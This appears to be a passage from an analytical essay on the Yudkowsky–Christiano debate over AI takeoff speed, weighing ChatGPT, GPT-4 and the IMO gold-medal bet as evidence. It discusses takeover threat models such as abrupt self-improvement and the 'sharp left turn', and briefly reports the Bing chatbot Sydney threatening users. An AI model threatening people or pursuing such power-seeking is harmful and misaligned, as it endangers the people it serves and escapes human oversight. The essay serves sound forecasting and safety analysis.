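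GPT-4's exam results were also uneven. In advanced school calculus, GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade and GPT-4 got the second highest, but their grades in English literature were the same. GPT-4's competitive programming rating was 392, up from GPT-3.5's 260 but still below 95% of human competitors. Two models are too few to establish a trend, so none of these differences shows a discontinuity. They do show that knowing GPT-4 is better at predicting text isn't enough to predict which exams it will pass.

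Later research explains part of the gap. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) traced much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 35% but that of one wrong answer from 10% to 40%. The model now picks the wrong answer even though it has become better at predicting the correct one.

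The problem is common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of the tasks they examined, or 39%. On other tasks, performance improved erratically, got worse with scale or showed no trend. Abilities still depend on loss, however. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models that learn from the same data and reach the same perplexity have the same abilities, even when nobody could have said beforehand what those abilities would be.

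Yudkowsky was therefore largely right that predicting a model's loss doesn't tell us what the model can do. But he hadn't predicted GPT-4's abilities either. The unpredictability of these abilities weakens any claim to know what comes next, including the claim that AI will suddenly leap to superintelligence.

### From a scaling surprise to an abrupt takeoff

Someone could still use Yudkowsky's mistake to argue for abrupt takeoff. He had followed the field for two decades and misjudged how far a familiar method would go, so developers could misjudge where the dangerous threshold lies and cross it without noticing. That is a good reason for caution, but it concerns how much warning people will get, not how fast an AI will gain power. An AI could cross a threshold unexpectedly and still take years to become much more powerful. Forecasts can also be wrong in the other direction. OpenAI's next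 big model after GPT-4 improved less than many had hoped.

GPT-4 also counted against part of Yudkowsky's view. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson apologised for once telling Yudkowsky that human-level AI might be thousands of years away. But he added in his own defence that Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen progress through pure scaling either, and seemed to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Yudkowsky's remarks to Fridman about a final discovery support this. Such a discovery would give a clear reason for progress to be abrupt, since only one laboratory would have it. If bigger versions of a known design are enough, rivals can see what is coming and follow.

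Yudkowsky draws a different lesson. In 2008 he had debated takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to consist of many specialised systems full of hand-coded human knowledge. Yudkowsky expected a carefully designed architecture with several parts that would learn from data. Actual AI systems turned out simpler than either man had imagined, and Yudkowsky told Patel that this outcome was on his side of the debate, even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. This is a fair description of how people build AI, but it is much weaker evidence about the speed of takeoff, which was the other half of the argument with Hanson.

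The simplicity also made him more pessimistic about safety. He had expected AI to contain separate systems, like the brain's visual cortex, that people might have examined one at a time. Instead, the program is a simple stack of layers, and almost everything that matters is in numbers nobody can read.

When Patel asked whether the steady progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 made a gradual takeoff more likely, Yudkowsky said that he had come to expect "a bit more" that AI would spend time near human level, and that GPT-4 was already staying there longer than he had pictured. He thought his mistake was a predictable one, because an AI with every ability is easier to imagine than one with a strange selection of them. His view had begun to shift before ChatGPT. In 2021 he wrote that scaling alone might take AI to human level or beyond without self-improvement, which made a pause at that level more plausible.

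Yudkowsky still expected an abrupt takeoff. He told Patel that at some point AI systems will be better than people at building AI, and "that is the point at which you definitely start to see foom". Until then, he said, an AI might have to wait for its developers to pay for the next giant training run. Patel asked how long this stage would last, and Yudkowsky shrugged. He said all this had changed his model of intelligence "very little".

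The gradual view predicted a long run of useful models that fall short of superhuman, but the abrupt view allows for one too, so observing it favours the gradual view only modestly. If several such years had a 90% chance under the gradual view and a 50% chance under the abrupt view, observing them would give about 0.85 bits of evidence for the gradual view. Yudkowsky never gave a figure, but his would presumably have been lower than the gradual view's, since he admits that he hadn't pictured this stage much.

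### Others who expect an abrupt takeoff

Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI mostly argued that the new models told people little about the danger to come. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, MIRI's Nate Soares had described a "sharp left turn", at which an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to fields such as physics and bioengineering while its good behaviour does not. ChatGPT made no such leap, and Soares addressed its apparent harmlessness in a November 2023 essay. He argued that AI systems didn't seem to want anything for more or less the same reason that they couldn't carry out long and difficult projects. As they learned to work around obstacles over months, they would start to behave as if they wanted things. If he is right, GPT-4's apparent harmlessness is no reason to expect its successors to be harmless.

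A month after GPT-4's release, Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, explained why he expected disaster. He worried about the point at which an AI would have the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. He expected such a system to surpass human scientists quickly, and he based this more on general features of intelligence, hardware and human evolution than on GPT-4's test scores.

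The releases affected what MIRI did more than what its leaders believed. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky described a "tiny flash of hope" on hearing that people outside the industry who were told of the danger tended to say that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 put policy first, public communication second and technical research third, with an international halt as the goal. Its leaders had already concluded that research on making AI safe was too far behind to succeed in time, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave them a larger audience for that view.

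Yudkowsky and Soares addressed that audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish "easy calls" about where a process will end from "hard calls" about the route and the timing. How far ChatGPT's underlying method would go was a hard call, and Yudkowsky had got it wrong. They don't claim to know whether language models can become superintelligent or whether that will take another invention like the transformer. They give the example of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which threatened some of its users in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. No engineer had written those threats into a program, and none could stop them by removing a line of code.

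The book says little about takeoff speed. In a review, the magazine editor Clara Collier objected that its argument needs a sudden leap, which the book hardly defends. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't need one. Even if progress were gradual, he argued, there would still be a first time that developers had an AI able to kill everyone, and they would have to get it right with no chance to practice. This makes the case for danger more robust, but it also means that evidence of gradual progress, from GPT-4 or anything later, would no longer reassure MIRI much.

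Not everyone who expected an abrupt takeoff shared Yudkowsky's surprise. Gwern Branwen had argued in 2020 that GPT-3 showed how much more could be gained from size alone, so it was possible to expect an abrupt takeoff without underestimating scaling. Yudkowsky told Patel that Branwen was the real winner of the debate with Hanson.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to make AI safe, still holds the part of the theory that GPT-4 made Yudkowsky doubt. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from June 2025, he argues that language models will not become superintelligent, however useful they are. He expects superintelligence to require a different kind of AI, built around a fairly simple learning method like the one he believes the human cortex uses. Once researchers find that method, he thinks it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from a system that seems irrelevant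 to one that is superintelligent.

Byrnes thinks steady progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and beyond is almost no evidence about takeoff, because he expects takeoff to come from a different kind of system, built with a new method. His view is consistent, but very little could count against it before that method appears. The best available test is whether language models stop improving, and so far they haven't.

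## Whether either side could claim vindication

### What the two men claimed

Yudkowsky and Christiano, unlike Byrnes, both thought progress in language models could bear on their disagreement, so either might have claimed ChatGPT or GPT-4 as a success. In his main statements about the two releases, Yudkowsky did not claim success on takeoff. He called ChatGPT a commercialization of older technology and admitted that GPT-4 went further than he had expected. He did claim a point against Hanson, but it was about how people would build AI.

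In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, in which he argued that AI systems would gradually get better at improving themselves, with no single crucial threshold. He gave his reading of ChatGPT in January 2023, in replies to a critic under his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. At OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for AI progress as $10 billion of extra investment.

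Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an effect because people had badly underestimated what language models could already do, and that something else, probably GPT-4, would eventually have corrected them. In his view, the training technique mattered less than OpenAI's decision to build an assistant for ordinary users that anybody could try. He guessed that without the release, powerful AI would arrive only one to four weeks later, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

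Christiano was defending his past research here, and he didn't offer ChatGPT as evidence against Yudkowsky. Some people who followed the debate did conclude in 2023 that a gradual takeoff had become more likely. Others objected that takeoff in Christiano's sense hadn't begun, since AI had made no visible difference to the growth of the world economy. Their objection is correct for his main forecast, which is that world output will double in four years before it doubles in one. Neither release could confirm that forecast, but each could strengthen or weaken the premises behind it.

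### The case for the gradual view

OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, months before the November release, and developers had been paying to use a close relative, text-davinci-002, since the spring. Two days before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which added RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. Anyone who had tried each model as it came out would have seen a series of steps, and ChatGPT was probably one of the smaller ones.

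Christiano said, though, that abilities had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their models were far weaker. Most of the public therefore saw more than two years of progress in a single week. Yudkowsky's remark that the technology dated from about 2018 does not account for this progress.

ChatGPT had economic precursors too. By Christiano's account, before OpenAI began charging for it, applications built on language models were making hundreds of millions of dollars, and start-ups in the field were raising money at billion-dollar valuations. Google and Anthropic had chatbots that they hadn't opened to the general public. OpenAI had also predicted GPT-4's loss almost exactly from much smaller models.

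All this fits Christiano's 2021 expectation that the size of visible steps would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release something. But both theories allow public attention to jump, so the rush to ChatGPT gives the gradual view almost no support. GPT-4 does give it some support, because Yudkowsky had guessed in writing that quality would stall.

### The case for the abrupt view

ChatGPT had a million users within five days, according to Altman. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application on record at the time. OpenAI had presented it as a research preview and didn't expect such growth. In late 2022 the company reportedly told investors to expect $200 million of revenue in 2023. By December 2023, according to press reports, it was bringing in revenue at a rate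 of about $1.6 billion a year.

The user figures don't help Yudkowsky much either, since he hadn't forecast them. Revenue is more relevant, because Christiano expected it to rise steadily. OpenAI's revenue rose much faster than the company had planned, but it was still tiny compared with the $100 billion a year that Christiano had said he would find crazy.

A better argument starts from Yudkowsky's idea that a system's usefulness may leap once the last missing piece is in place. Christiano's critic thought RLHF was such a piece. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney, the Bing chatbot that threatened users, without RLHF. If so, the critic argued, RLHF made the difference between a product that could make money and one that couldn't. Another commenter pointed out that average scores on ordinary tests don't measure how a model will behave when users try to make it misbehave.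 So a modest gain on the technical measure could accompany a large gain in what a company can safely sell.

This argument depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained its model, and the timing doesn't fit it well. OpenAI had been selling access to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), since January 2022 without any comparable rush. Anthropic had its own RLHF system. If RLHF was what earlier models lacked, it was in place for most of a year before the public noticed.

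### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on one question they could use to score their forecasts. It was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each, split evenly between two sessions of four and a half hours.

Yudkowsky and Christiano arrived at this question in November 2021, after Yudkowsky had named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a bold forecast too. They found no clean disagreement of that kind that would be resolved before what Christiano called "the end of days".

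At first Christiano thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He changed his mind within the week, after looking at past problems and at the scores that had earned medals. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of gold at 8%, and the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years at 4%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16% for gold and didn't revise it, so Christiano treated his figure as 16%. They were betting for epistemic credit:

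| Outcome | Christiano's odds | Yudkowsky's odds | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | log2(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | log2(92/84) = 0.13 bits to Christiano |

By his own odds, Christiano expected to gain only about 0.04 bits (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1). Yudkowsky, by his, expected to gain about 0.05 bits (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13). An observer who had trusted both equally and took the scoring literally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold. Christiano suggested this at first, then added that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

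In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, which is silver-medal standard and one point short of gold. According to the company's statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, people had first translated the problems into formal mathematical language, and the programs took up to three days on some of them. Another point would not have won Yudkowsky the bet, because its time limit was the same as for human contestants.

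Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on the prediction market Manifold how he would judge the result. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose or in a formal language, but only fully correct answers would count. Its developers had to finish it before the contest and couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Yudkowsky had once said the ability would exist "by end of 2025", which might have allowed an attempt after the contest. Christiano said he would have given that version a chance of about 10%. At one point before the contest, traders on Manifold put the chance of gold at 45%.

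In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its language model had solved the first five problems. The models worked within the time limit and wrote their proofs in prose. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Manifold's question would resolve to yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged success. A later comment under Christiano's post reports that it did so "with Paul confirming", which meant that Yudkowsky won his one bit.

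### The hardest problem, and some luck

Christiano's other forecast, that AI would not solve the hardest problem, takes more care to judge. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. By the everyday meaning of "hardest", the forecast looks wrong. But Christiano had defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

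In 2024 problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selects problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. In 2025 problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selects problem 6, which neither company's model solved. The forecast held in both years, but this doesn't favor Christiano over Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky never gave his own figure for it.

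The problems set at the 2025 IMO happened to favor both men. The research group Epoch AI, in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), compared them using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower. This made gold easier for a system good at routine problems, and Yudkowsky might have lost the bet on a more typical set. Only two other problems since 2000 had been rated 50, which helped Christiano's forecast about the hardest one.

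Epoch AI concluded that the medals revealed little about what AI could do. In May 2025 an experimental Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro could sometimes solve the hardest of the five IMO problems that the winning models got right. Epoch was impressed instead by the new models' reliability, since each had only one submission and still produced five proofs without a gap.

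But Epoch was comparing the medals with models a few months old, while the bet was about AI progress since 2021. Compared with 2021, the result was a large surprise, though most of the unexpected progress came before the contest. Christiano had already written on Manifold that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

Other forecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) had given gold by 2025 an average chance of 2.3%. The AI experts in the tournament had given 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure. If we treat the three forecasts as answers to the same question, Christiano beats the superforecasters by 1.8 bits and Yudkowsky beats them by 2.8. However, Yudkowsky still thought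 that AI would probably not win gold by then, and a commenter under Christiano's post who gave 30% would have beaten him by 0.9 bits.

### Why a win on pace is weak evidence of abruptness

Before the result was known, Christiano wrote that if he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would also raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social obstacles than on gradual scaling.

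The second change, from 30% to 50%, multiplies the odds by 7/3. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, his figures imply that he thought it had about a 13% chance in a world heading for an abrupt takeoff and about a 6% chance in a world heading for a gradual one. He added that he would change his estimate by less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened.

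He also listed the limits of a gold medal as evidence. Companies had invested little in theorem proving, so a surprise there wouldn't test his claim that crowded fields improve smoothly. The field also had almost no trend to extrapolate and little economic importance. And he thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods, so the result wouldn't settle any deep question about intelligence.

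The bet also depended only on when AI would reach a certain score. Suppose one AI's score rises from zero by a steady four points a year, and another's by a steady eight. The first reaches 35 in just under nine years and the second in about four and a half, but neither makes a jump. A forecaster who expected the slower rise and saw the faster one would lose a bet on the date, despite being right that the rise would be steady.

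AI scored 28 points at the IMO in 2024 and 35 in 2025, so there was a year's warning before gold. But the 2024 programs were built for mathematics, while the 2025 models were general language models, which had improved quickly. Epoch AI notes that no model did well at first on the US olympiad in March 2025. Four months later, two models had gold at the IMO. This jump looks the most abrupt, but there was an intermediate step in May, when Google's model solved the problem.

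The change of method also weakens one of Christiano's excuses. He had mainly worried about a traditional theorem prover winning gold in a lucky year, and thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems. The gold came from language models, which by 2025 were about as crowded as any field in AI, so he can't attribute all of the surprise to neglect. But two rival companies reached the same score in the same week by solving the same five problems. That is close to what Christiano expects of a crowded field, whereas in Yudkowsky's picture of an abrupt takeoff, one system gets far ahead of everything else.
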